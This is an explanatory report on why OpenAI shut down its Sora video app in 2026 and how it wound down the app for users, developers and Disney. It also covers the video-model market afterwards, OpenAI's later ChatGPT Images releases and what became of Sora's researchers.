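The technology writer Siegler recalls in *So Long, Sora* that a press report about two weeks before the closure suggested Sora was finished as a separate app. Moving it into ChatGPT would have been a reasonable response to the falling numbers, because people already made pictures there and wouldn't have needed another app to make a video.

The research team was about to train a new model that would generate video in ChatGPT. Jin and Toonkel write that OpenAI cancelled the training run after working out what it would cost, but they don't give the amount. The company first intended to keep selling video features through ChatGPT, then decided to drop Sora altogether.

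OpenAI could have put the existing Sora 2 model into ChatGPT without training anything new, but the product was ageing. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora 2 Pro was 19th on a public ranking of video models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, reports that industry sources also described Sora as lagging behind its competitors. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to pay for the training run it had just cancelled, and probably for others after it.

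Video in ChatGPT would also have been expensive if it had become popular. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had made one 10-second clip a week, at Forbes's figure of $1.30 each, the clips would have cost about $1.5 million a day, more than the entire Sora app was reportedly losing. OpenAI could have limited video to paying users or set a low quota, but it would have been training a costly model for a feature that few people could use much.

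OpenAI made these decisions during a wider search for things to cut. In mid-March, Fidji Simo told an all-hands meeting that Altman, Mark Chen and other leaders were choosing areas to make less of a priority. Arámburo (2026) summarised the Journal's account of the meeting for Reuters on 16 March, in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*. Simo's most widely quoted line was "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly pivoting to a focus on business and productivity only*. She also said that OpenAI had to "nail" productivity, particularly for businesses.

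Closing Sora went further than the December code red, when Altman asked for a temporary pause on side projects. OpenAI's leaders now thought launching so many products at once had left the company vulnerable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas browser* (2026). They wanted to concentrate on coding tools and business customers.

The meeting gave Sora's staff some warning that cuts were coming, but Siegler writes that the closure apparently still surprised them. It came eight days after the press reported Simo's speech. In his note to employees, Altman praised their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs".

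### Spud and the demand for chips

Spud was the code name of OpenAI's next major language model. Accounts of its progress in late March differed. Axios cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had completed initial development, while Jin and Toonkel reported that the company was weeks away from finishing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as a new pre-trained model, the product of about two years of research, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. After pre-training, OpenAI has the model practise solving problems and then adjusts its behaviour for users. Both reports could therefore be correct, with pre-training complete and weeks of work left on the later stages.

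OpenAI wanted Sora's chips mainly to run the products that came next. Jin and Toonkel write that the company needed computing power for the coding and enterprise products that would run on Spud. Running these products, called inference, can take a lot of compute because they are agents. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while a coding agent calls the model at every step as it reads files, writes a change, runs the program, looks at the errors and tries again.

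Heath (2026) reports in the newsletter Sources that OpenAI was winding down side projects to move resources toward coding agents, because it had realised that they were useful for much more than coding. The company planned a "superapp" that would combine Codex, ChatGPT and a web browser.

If the entire reported loss went to renting GPUs at the price Forbes gave, Sora would have been using about 21,000 of them, so closing the app could free roughly that many for other work. Cancelling the training run freed more, but the amount can't be estimated without knowing the run's cost.

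OpenAI was short of compute generally, so it had reason to want Sora's chips even if they would not make a decisive difference on their own. At the same staff meeting, it handed Altman's oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could spend his time raising money and securing data centres and other computing resources.

### How Altman and Brockman explained it

OpenAI mentioned compute only briefly on the day of the announcement. It said it was discontinuing Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), and that the researchers would work on world simulation for robotics. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI was giving compute to whatever drove the most long-term economic value.

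Altman gave his fullest explanation on the podcast *Mostly Human with Laurie Segall*, released on 2 April. He summarized it as "It's always about compute." He said OpenAI had stopped promising projects before, when it saw that something more important was about to work. For example, it had closed several projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate its researchers and compute on GPT-3, the 2020 language model. He said he had not expected, three or six months earlier, that the next models and their agents would bring the company to that point again. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes this part of the interview at length.

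Segall also asked about adding Sora to ChatGPT. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing it before the "compute crunch" but had realised that it would create incentives leading to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", according to the podcast producer's announcement, iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). He probably meant competing for people's attention. A video service in ChatGPT would have competed with TikTok and Instagram, which succeed by keeping people watching, and some OpenAI employees had disliked the Sora app for that reason from the start.

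This second reason may be sincere, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. OpenAI had launched a social video app only six months earlier and could have foreseen the same incentives then, but the compute shortage had become more urgent since.

Brockman added a technical reason in his interview with Kantrowitz. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and said it was very hard to keep developing both while compute was limited. Image generation could stay because OpenAI had built it on the GPT architecture. Speech, which he described as the same model with slight changes, could stay too.

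That explains why OpenAI closed Sora but kept investing in images. A general shortage of chips doesn't explain it, because images use compute too. Brockman also pointed out that images were very popular in ChatGPT. Either the shared architecture or this popularity could have saved the image generator. Images had both advantages and video had neither, so OpenAI didn't have to decide which mattered more.

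Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. Brockman answered, "Absolutely, yes," but he thought the company had to make a bet. He believed that text models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI would make no progress if it spread its effort in many directions.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Altman and Brockman had some reason to emphasise compute, because having more good ideas than its chips can support makes a company look better than users losing interest in its app. Press coverage also looks more unanimous than it is. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Tangermann's article and several others repeat Jin and Toonkel's reporting, adding interpretation but little new evidence.

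Still, the order of events supports the compute explanation. OpenAI first wanted to close the separate app but keep video, then gave up video as well, and any explanation has to account for both decisions.

**Weak demand** explains why OpenAI closed the Sora app. Downloads had fallen for two months in a row and the app earned little. Weak demand explains less well why OpenAI kept video out of ChatGPT, which had an enormous audience and could have offered video to people who never installed Sora. Executives may have concluded from the app's decline that people would soon tire of AI video in ChatGPT too. But an unpopular feature would have used little compute once OpenAI had trained the model, so weak demand alone gave OpenAI no urgent reason to rule video out, though it was a much better reason not to pay for the training run.

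**Copyright and deepfakes** had caused trouble from the first weeks. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until his estate complained and OpenAI removed his likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association objected to the app, and OpenAI tightened its copyright controls. AP's headline on the closure mentioned the concern about deepfakes (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* pointed out that ending Sora removed a category of legal and safety risk.

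That was a benefit, but probably not the main reason. OpenAI had been planning to move video into ChatGPT, which would have brought the same risks to a far larger audience. In the weeks before the closure, it was also testing a version of Sora with extra safeguards for companies such as Disney. Tangermann, a harsh critic of the app, also reads the Journal's reporting as evidence that compute mattered more than legal liability.

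OpenAI valued its chips so highly in March because of **competition from Anthropic**. Anthropic's newest tools had made investors fear that AI would replace ordinary business software, causing a brief stock-market selloff. Jin and Toonkel write that OpenAI had fallen further behind, realised it had to put more resources into productivity tools, and began looking for areas to cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* calls this pressure the real reason Sora closed.

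Brockman disputed part of this. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been behind on making its coding tools work well with messy, real-world software but had since caught up. Even if he was right, OpenAI would have needed plenty of compute to stay level. The competition and the shortage are parts of the same explanation, because chips were scarce and Anthropic had shown how much money a company could make by using them for something other than video.

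**The planned share listing** is harder to judge as a cause. Jin and Toonkel reported that executives looked at Sora more critically as OpenAI tightened its spending ahead of an initial public offering (IPO). The Journal reported that the company might list as early as the fourth quarter. OpenAI submitted a confidential filing to the US securities regulator in June but had not decided on a date, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

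Savings of a million dollars a day, or about $365 million a year, would hardly have impressed investors when OpenAI was completing a funding round of more than $120 billion the same week. They might have cared more about whether the company looked disciplined. On the day it closed Sora, OpenAI also gave up on handling shoppers' purchases itself in favour of helping them browse products. Handling payments needs few AI chips compared with making video, so the shortage of compute can't fully explain the wider retreat. Simo's complaint about distraction fits the shopping change better, and Altman spoke of concentrating "product capacity" as well as compute.

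*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing that September, saying OpenAI had a lot of safety work to do first. The listing could still have mattered in March, when executives expected it to come soon. But the delay suggests that OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry if it had known it wouldn't list that year.

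Fudan University's *After the Wave* (2026) attributes the closure to operating costs, competition and changing priorities. That is fair but incomplete, because the causes did not all affect the same decision. Low use and high losses were enough to end the app. The best explanation for why OpenAI did not move video into ChatGPT is the cost of the next training run when Spud and the coding products also needed chips.

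It is unclear how much of OpenAI's compute the cancelled run would have taken. If it was only a small part, the executives' explanation would look much weaker, and their doubts about demand or their wish to simplify the company would matter more as reasons for closing Sora.

### Did OpenAI put ChatGPT first?

"Putting ChatGPT first" describes the December code red well but the March decision poorly, because the March decision took a planned feature away from ChatGPT. The products that Jin and Toonkel say needed Sora's chips were for programmers and businesses.

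ChatGPT remained a priority, though. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems for people. He expected ChatGPT to become the personal assistant, and said that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. He also disagreed that the company was simply moving from consumers to businesses, since the superapp would serve both.

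The Financial Times reported in February that OpenAI was moving resources to the language models behind ChatGPT. That describes the March decision better than "putting ChatGPT first" does. ChatGPT and Codex could both use Spud, whereas a new Sora model would have given ChatGPT a video generator but wouldn't have helped Codex.

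## How Sora was shut down: users, developers and Disney

OpenAI closed Sora in stages between March and September 2026. It announced the decision without any dates, then gave app users about a month and developers six months.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Withdrew the original Sora in the United States, leaving Sora 2 |
| 24 March | Announced the end of the app, website and API |
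| 26 April | Closed the app and website |
| 24 September | Closed the API |

OpenAI first retired Sora 1 in the United States. In a developer forum notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, it advised people to download their old images and videos and told them that Sora 2 would be their only video tool from then on. Eleven days later, it announced that Sora 2 was closing too.

Executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, according to a Reuters story carried by CGTN (2026), but other staff continued as normal. On 23 March OpenAI published a blog post about Sora's safety standards. Some members of the Sora team learned of the closure only the next morning.

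### What users could keep

Users could request an export of their work from a web page and receive an email when it was ready. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* recommends doing this as soon as possible because the company will permanently delete all data connected with a person's use of Sora, though it has not said when. In August, four months after the app closed, users could still export their videos, and OpenAI still said only that it might offer a final export window.

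The export covers content that a user created. OpenAI's instructions don't mention clips that other people made with that user's face, although putting friends into videos was one of the app's main attractions.

The closure also took down the Sora website's image generator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. People who made pictures there could use ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI added a link to ChatGPT's image tool at the top of its old Sora 2 announcement. OpenAI had no replacement tool for people who made videos. Users could spend their unused credits on Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software.

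### What developers were offered

Developers could make clips as long as 12 seconds through the API, and paid up to 50 cents per second for the highest-resolution Sora 2 Pro video, according to Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API*.

OpenAI gave developers exactly six months to stop using Sora, the minimum notice it promises for a generally available model, but offered no replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retiring models, lists no recommended replacement for the Videos API or any of the five Sora 2 entries. Every other model on the August list of upcoming shutdowns had a successor. A developer who used GPT-4 could switch to a newer GPT model and test the results, but one who used Sora had to find another company and rewrite the software for its API.

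OpenAI's policy allows some customers to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but the company has not announced this for Sora. By November, OpenAI no longer listed Sora among its upcoming shutdowns, which fits with the API having closed on schedule.

Some developers asked OpenAI to publish Sora 2's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with powerful enough hardware could run it without OpenAI. *Release Sora 2 open weights before shutdown*, a post on OpenAI's forum, proposed a series of versions, starting with a small one for home computers. It argued that small studios had built their working methods around Sora, and that OpenAI had already released the weights of some language models. Other users were sympathetic but doubtful. One suspected that newer models had overtaken Sora, and another wondered whether a home computer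 could run it. The post had drawn only four replies and 972 views by November, according to the forum's list of topics.

A second post, *Save the Sora 2 API and please do not discontinue*, suggested making parts of the API open source or crowdfunding it. A reply written in OpenAI's name said the ideas would be passed on, but that there was no change of plans to announce.

OpenAI had plausible reasons to keep the weights. Anyone who had them could remove the safeguards against deepfakes, and the model might still be worth something to another company. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI was negotiating in October to hand Sora to a film start-up, though it was unclear whether the start-up would get the weights.

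### The Disney agreement

OpenAI and Disney announced their agreement on 11 December 2025, ten days after Altman's code red memo. Disney (2025) said in its press release that, for three years, Sora users could make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. The licence also covered costumes, vehicles and settings, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney would show a selection of the videos on its streaming service, Disney+. It also planned to build products with OpenAI's API and give ChatGPT to its employees.

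Disney was to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. OpenAI would have paid for Disney's characters entirely in warrants rather than cash, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney would therefore have profited from the licence mostly if OpenAI's value rose.

Disney also wanted to show that AI companies could pay for characters instead of copying them. Jin and Toonkel report that Disney had sent Google a letter the day before the announcement, demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale".

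Disney said in December that its agreement with OpenAI still depended on negotiating the final contracts and on approval by both companies' boards, so it was never as firm as much of the coverage implied. Disney's characters were supposed to arrive in Sora in early 2026, and in February Bob Iger told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. But OpenAI closed Sora before users could make anything with the characters, according to 404 Media.

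Disney also expected to begin using Sora in its own work as early as that spring, through a business version that OpenAI was testing. Selected executives would have used it for anything from marketing campaigns to special effects, without giving OpenAI access to the results. This was arguably a more promising use of Sora than the app, since a studio can pay far more for a useful clip than someone making jokes for friends, but it needed the same scarce chips.

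### How much warning Disney had

Reports differ on how much notice Disney got, partly because they measure it from different events. Reuters' source said that Disney and OpenAI staff were working together on a Sora project on the evening of Monday 23 March, and that the Disney team heard about the closure 30 minutes after the meeting. The source called it "a big rug-pull". Jin and Toonkel write that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before the public announcement on Tuesday.

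Both accounts can be right, because the half hour is counted from Monday's meeting and the hour is counted back from Tuesday's announcement. The people at Disney who were working with OpenAI probably heard on Monday, and many Disney executives on Tuesday. If so, some people at Disney knew before parts of the Sora team did.

OpenAI may have had no duty to give more notice, the lawyer Michael Traube says in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*. He adds that it is unclear whether the two companies had fallen out over terms. It was still an awkward way to treat a company that had agreed to invest a billion dollars. Fortune (2026) counted the collapse among the troubles of Josh D'Amaro's first week as Disney's chief executive.

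Disney lost little money because the deal never closed. Two Reuters sources and a separate Axios source said no money changed hands. Disney did lose a plan for Disney+ and several months of work.

The licence had also covered ChatGPT Images, which OpenAI kept and was still improving. The companies could in principle have saved that half of the agreement, but they wound down the whole partnership. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI was "working hard" with Disney to find something they could still do together, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Jin and Toonkel described the relationship at the end of March as "effectively dormant", and Disney was by then talking to more than a dozen other possible partners about AI tools. Disney was still pursuing the technology in November, when its new technology chief, Karandeep Anand, was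 trying to unite the company's divisions behind one approach to AI, which caused some tension, according to Cheng (2026), in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*.

### Criticism over harm already done

Closing the app did not remove copies of Sora videos already circulating on other sites, so people whose faces had appeared in them without their consent could not end their involvement as Disney could.

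AP reported that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures only after families and an actors' union protested. A private person would have found it much harder to apply such pressure.

Sam Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI. He told Field that he wasn't sorry to lose a tool for making "AI slop", but was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not in response to real harm. He said that in six months Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they saw, whether it was a joke or footage of a war. He expected the consequences to "reverberate even if the app is gone".

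The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished parts of Field's article under a headline about the "lack of redress" for these harms. Redress could mean help removing copies, a way to find out who made a video, or compensation. In its statement on the closure, OpenAI discussed compute and robotics research but mentioned none of these. The day before, it had promised stronger safeguards for Sora, including stricter protection for videos featuring children and teenagers, but such safeguards only affect new videos.

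Deleting Sora's data could help people affected by harmful clips by removing OpenAI's own copies, but it could also hurt them by destroying records needed to trace who made the clips. OpenAI has not said whether it will keep any records for this purpose.

### The video market after Sora

Sora 2 Pro did better on other rankings than on Artificial Analysis's, where its 19th place when OpenAI announced the closure makes it look weak. On 12 May an OpenAI model was fourth of 39 on the text-to-video ranking by Arena (2026), formerly LM Arena, behind models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Google. The model was almost certainly Sora 2 Pro, which CodeSOTA (2026) had listed fourth in March with nearly the same score.

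Both rankings turn blind votes between pairs of clips into an Elo score, a system borrowed from chess. Under the standard formula, a model with score $R_A$ should beat one with score $R_B$ in this share of votes:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked Sora 2 Pro 13th in June with 1,072 points. Its exact place matters less than it seems, because it was far behind the top two models but close to the next ten. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse shared the lead with 1,211 points, so voters should have preferred either of them to Sora about 69% of the time. A Kling model was third with only 1,099 points, enough to beat Sora in 54% of votes.

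Sora 2 Pro's price was a bigger weakness. At $30 per minute of video, it was the most expensive model on the list. An updated version of the ordinary Sora 2 cost $6 per minute and scored slightly higher, although the difference was within the margin of error.

By November the leaders had changed again. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video rankings on 5 November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. The following week, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put two ByteDance models in sixth and seventh place and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in eighth.

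SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, ranked companies differently in October for turning still pictures into video. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax came first with 71.5 points, followed by Google with 67.4, Alibaba with 66.6 and xAI with 65.8. ByteDance and Kling were close behind. Models score zero on any task their restrictions prevent them from completing, including restrictions on showing real people, and this lowered Google's and ByteDance's scores. Google has the best claim to the lead in late 2026, but several Chinese companies are close enough that the winner depends on the test.

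Developers who had wanted Sora's weights also had a good alternative by then. A model with open weights was in the top three of a November ranking based on Artificial Analysis's scores, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

Investors had not lost interest in video either. In early November Kling completed a share sale to outside investors that valued it at about $18 billion, more than the market value of its parent company, Kuaishou. The valuation reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that Kling makes money. Competition was also pushing prices down. Google cut its price by 30% when it took the lead, and the Chinese company Shengshu offered a new model from 0.09 yuan per second, a little over one US cent. OpenAI had charged developers ten cents per second for Sora 2.

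## From DALL-E to ChatGPT Images

OpenAI also retired its DALL-E models in 2026, but it kept releasing better image models to replace them. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 left the API on 12 May, after the Sora app closed but before the Sora API did. OpenAI released four new image models between December 2025 and November 2026, and by the end of that period people were making 4 billion images a week.

### The end of DALL-E

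OpenAI told developers on 14 November 2025 that it would remove both DALL-E models on 12 May 2026. The announcement came 17 days before Altman's code red memo and almost three months before the Financial Times published its report, so neither can have caused the decision.

DALL-E's retirement is weak evidence of trouble on the image team, because DALL-E already had a successor. GPT-4o had taken over as ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025, and OpenAI was still running two older models for developers who hadn't switched. Even a well-funded image team would have wanted to stop running them. The date of the retirement doesn't prove that the team was doing well, though, because the Financial Times' sources complained about "recent months", which could include November.

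OpenAI's forum post *Deprecation Reminder* advised developers to try GPT Image 1.5 or the smaller GPT Image 1 mini. In *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*, ITdaily expected ChatGPT users to notice little difference, although developers would have to adapt their software.

OpenAI soon retired the replacements as well:

| Model | Released | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | 12 May 2026 |
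| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | 12 May 2026 |
| GPT Image 1 | March 2025, in ChatGPT | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 16 December 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| GPT Image 2 | 21 April 2026 | 10 February 2027 |
| GPT Image 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | No date in November |
| GPT Image 2.6 | 4 November 2026 | No date in November |

Six days after releasing GPT Image 2.6, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT Image 2, which will have lasted less than ten months. OpenAI kept DALL-E 3 for over two years, so retiring a model does not seem to be a sign of neglect.

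Developers who moved from DALL-E 3 to GPT Image 1.5 on OpenAI's advice had to move again by 1 December. In June OpenAI recommended GPT Image 2 for that second move, but in November it announced that it would retire that model too. By then it had also put image models in a group for which it promises at least three months' notice instead of six.

### What each new model added

OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 two weeks into the code red. According to OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the model was faster and better at editing than GPT Image 1, could render denser and smaller text, and cost developers 20% less. As a demonstration, OpenAI asked both models for a grid of 36 squares with a different item in each. OpenAI picked the examples, so they are weak evidence, but it also admitted that the results were still imperfect.

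The release gave images their own page in ChatGPT. According to Goldman, Fidji Simo wrote that OpenAI had originally designed the chat window for text, and she wanted the new page to feel like a "creative studio".

Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* puts GPT Image 1.5 second on LM Arena. Google's competing model, Nano Banana, had a name that people remembered. The investor Allie K. Miller told Goldman about an event where Mark Cuban mentioned Nano Banana to an audience of thousands. Miller thought most of them were new to AI and expected confusion, but they nodded.

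OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which runs on GPT Image 2, exactly four weeks after announcing the end of Sora. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), OpenAI called it "a new era of image generation". The main change was that the model could reason about a request before drawing, for longer or shorter depending on the mode. It can also search the web for facts it needs. This should help most with diagrams and infographics, which can look good and still be wrong.

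The model could also make up to eight consistent images from one prompt, and it handled text much better, especially in non-Latin scripts. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* points out that Google's Nano Banana Pro could already think before generating. Google had released it in November, five months before OpenAI matched that ability.

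Within 12 hours, users had voted Images 2.0 into first place on the Image Arena leaderboard, by the largest margin ever recorded there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. This is good evidence that OpenAI had overtaken Google in April, at least at making pictures people prefer. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because voters may not notice a wrong number in a chart. The lead may not have lasted until November.

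Images 2.5 mostly improved editing. Wheatley (2026) writes in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* that the previous version often degraded details the user wanted to keep during an edit. This matters more in long conversations, where small errors can build up across edits. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promised that earlier changes were more likely to survive later ones and that people in reference photos would look more like themselves.

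Users could also explain what they wanted without writing a long prompt, by drawing a rough layout in ChatGPT with a tool called Sketch or by commenting on the part of an image they wanted to change. Developers could choose between Flare, the faster default model, and Sunburst, which takes longer but follows edits more precisely. Both had two new top quality settings, and OpenAI charged the same rates per token as for GPT Image 2, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

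Images 2.6 followed only eight weeks later and added animated GIFs. Developers using the API could also set how complex an image should be and generate SVG files, which store a drawing as shapes instead of pixels and so stay sharp at any size. Another new control, markup-guided editing, also worked with some of the 2.5 models.

Both autumn releases were faster. OpenAI advertised up to 50% less waiting for Images 2.5, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced that Images 2.6 was 50% faster than 2.5. If that means one and a half times the speed, an image that took a minute with Images 2.0 would take about 20 seconds with Images 2.6, at best. OpenAI supported its claims for Images 2.5 with its own examples and customers' praise, which is weaker evidence than the blind votes for Images 2.0.

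With the GIFs, OpenAI returned to moving pictures on a much smaller scale, seven months after it announced the end of Sora. A GIF is a series of still frames, so a model that can keep eight pictures consistent already has much of what it needs to make one. The GIFs don't replace Sora, which could make clips with speech and sound effects. But they fit how OpenAI now worked, because it could add them to a product people already used without reopening a separate video app.

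### What 4 billion images a week means

Image generation was popular from the start. According to Neurohive, 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week after the March 2025 launch. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion in November, nearly six times the launch-week figure.

The growth between September and November is less certain. "More than 3 billion" could mean 3.1 billion or 3.6 billion. OpenAI also said the September total covered ChatGPT Images and the API, while the November total covered ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Codex users could already make images in September, so OpenAI may have counted those images without mentioning Codex. If it didn't, some of the increase came from adding Codex to the count.

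Neither total shows how many people made images. One person who asks for a logo and changes it nine times may add ten images to the count, and a company can generate thousands through the API without anyone looking at most of them. Since April, a single prompt has been able to produce eight images. OpenAI doesn't explain in its posts whether the totals include discarded drafts, or how many of the images come from paying customers.

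The figures still help show OpenAI's priorities, because every image takes compute. OpenAI says Flare can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. If every image used one chip for six seconds, 4 billion images a week would keep about 40,000 chips constantly busy, nearly twice the 21,000 or so implied by Sora's reported losses. The real number could be far higher or lower, because one chip may work on several images at once and one image may need several chips. But OpenAI was clearly willing to use a lot of compute for images after it stopped using it for video.

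Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, suggested why this could make business sense. She told the Financial Times that OpenAI's advantage had shifted from research to user behaviour, which she called "much stickier" (carried in The Irish Times). On this view, someone who keeps their drawings and half-finished edits in ChatGPT has a reason to come back even when Google's model is slightly better.

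All this compute went to inference, though, and the researchers complained that they couldn't get enough for their own projects. The usage figures show that OpenAI did not abandon image generation, but they are poor evidence of how it treated the researchers.

### Who makes the images

The most detailed public list of the team is in the credits for GPT Image 1.5. Gabriel Goh again led the research, and Adele Li led the product. The project's leadership also included Mark Chen and Prafulla Dhariwal, the head of multimodal work (models that handle pictures and sound as well as text). Goh and Chen both co-wrote the first DALL-E paper, so there was some continuity with the original team.

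The other two leaders, Bill Peebles (listed as Sora lead) and Aditya Ramesh (listed as world simulation lead), came from the video side. Both are also listed among the 21 research collaborators. Rohan Sahai, another of Sora's creators, is credited for work on the product.

OpenAI released this model during the code red, when Altman reportedly wanted Sora paused. He may have had some of the Sora team spend time on images instead. The credits don't give dates or hours, so these people could equally have helped earlier in the year or contributed tools that both teams used.

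The core team had 14 people, with ten more research contributors and six people working on core inference. According to *GPT Image 2 Team Revealed*, a page on an unofficial promotional site, Goh led 13 people who built GPT Image 2 in four months. The page also says that Goh joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on more theoretical questions before DALL-E, and that a team member named Yang had worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine and joined OpenAI in early 2025. The site is a weak source, but a team of 13 is plausible given the official credits four months earlier.

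Dhariwal's title suggests that the image team still belonged to his multimodal organisation in December 2025, as it had that March. It is unclear which part of the company the team belonged to by the end of 2026, whether the other leaders stayed in their roles for the autumn releases after Peebles left OpenAI in April, or how many researchers joined and left during the year.

### Two explanations for the complaint

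The image team may have been short of resources in 2025 and regained them after the code red. The Decoder reported that, under the December memo, resources would go toward ChatGPT's behaviour "and, more urgently, toward image generation". Altman would have had less reason to hurry if the team already had enough.

The releases then came faster. Images 2.0 came four months after GPT Image 1.5, Images 2.5 less than five months after that, and Images 2.6 two months later. Neurohive says GPT Image 2's architecture was completely rebuilt. If so, OpenAI probably had to train much of the model from scratch, which would have taken a lot of compute in the winter or early spring.

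But the faster pace may have had little to do with the image team's share of resources and may instead reflect the whole company speeding up. OpenAI was releasing language models quickly too, with GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of that month. Images 2.5 and 2.6 also look like smaller steps than Images 2.0, so counting releases exaggerates the change.

This explanation also has a problem with timing, because the Financial Times published the complaint about the team's neglect two months after Altman made images a priority. Its sources could have been describing the previous autumn, or the extra resources could have taken time to arrive, but the timing would still be a little odd.

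The other possibility is that OpenAI protected image work that helped ChatGPT and gave little to image research that didn't. The Financial Times' sources said the projects were neglected because they seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. That explanation fits experiments with no obvious place in the product much better than it fits ChatGPT's own image generator.

One person familiar with OpenAI's research told the Financial Times that "original blue-sky research" was difficult there, and that life outside the central teams was "increasingly political". An image researcher could have experienced life both inside and outside the central teams, with plenty of chips for the next ChatGPT release and very few for an idea of their own. The overlap with Sora makes this more likely, since someone who worked on both could have seen the image product succeed while their video research struggled.

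OpenAI's leaders made a similar distinction in public. In an interview for Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, Altman and Greg Brockman explained why they had cut Sora. They also promoted a coming model, probably Images 2.0, that they said "makes ridiculously great images". Brockman's reasons for keeping image generation were that it used the GPT architecture and that people loved it. Those are good reasons to keep the product, but they don't help a researcher who wants to try a different architecture.

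Some people outside OpenAI also thought image models mattered for research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said that Nano Banana felt particularly close to artificial general intelligence. Kantrowitz reminded Brockman of this in an exchange described in The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*.

The new features also fit this second explanation. OpenAI had already developed reasoning and web search, the biggest additions in Images 2.0, for its language models. The image team could gain a lot from that work without first winning compute for a separate line of research, which would also help explain how such a small team improved its product so quickly.

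Both explanations could be partly true, but the second is more likely to be the main one. It accounts for the sources' reasoning and for a complaint that appeared while the product was doing well. The extra push in December explains the faster releases even if the team had not been short of resources before. However, the Financial Times did not name any image project that OpenAI had turned down, which weakens the case for this explanation.

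## What became of Sora's researchers and technology

OpenAI closed Sora as a product in 2026, but the company said in March that the Sora research team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics", according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*.

That plan lasted less than eight months. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left in April. In November, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, because it now thought general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

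### How a video model could help a robot

Language models can learn from text already on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of robot movements for training robots, so OpenAI was paying people to produce one. *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises a January investigation by Business Insider, which found about 100 people working in three shifts at an OpenAI laboratory in San Francisco. They steered robot arms through jobs such as folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster while cameras recorded the scene. OpenAI was planning a second laboratory in Richmond, California.

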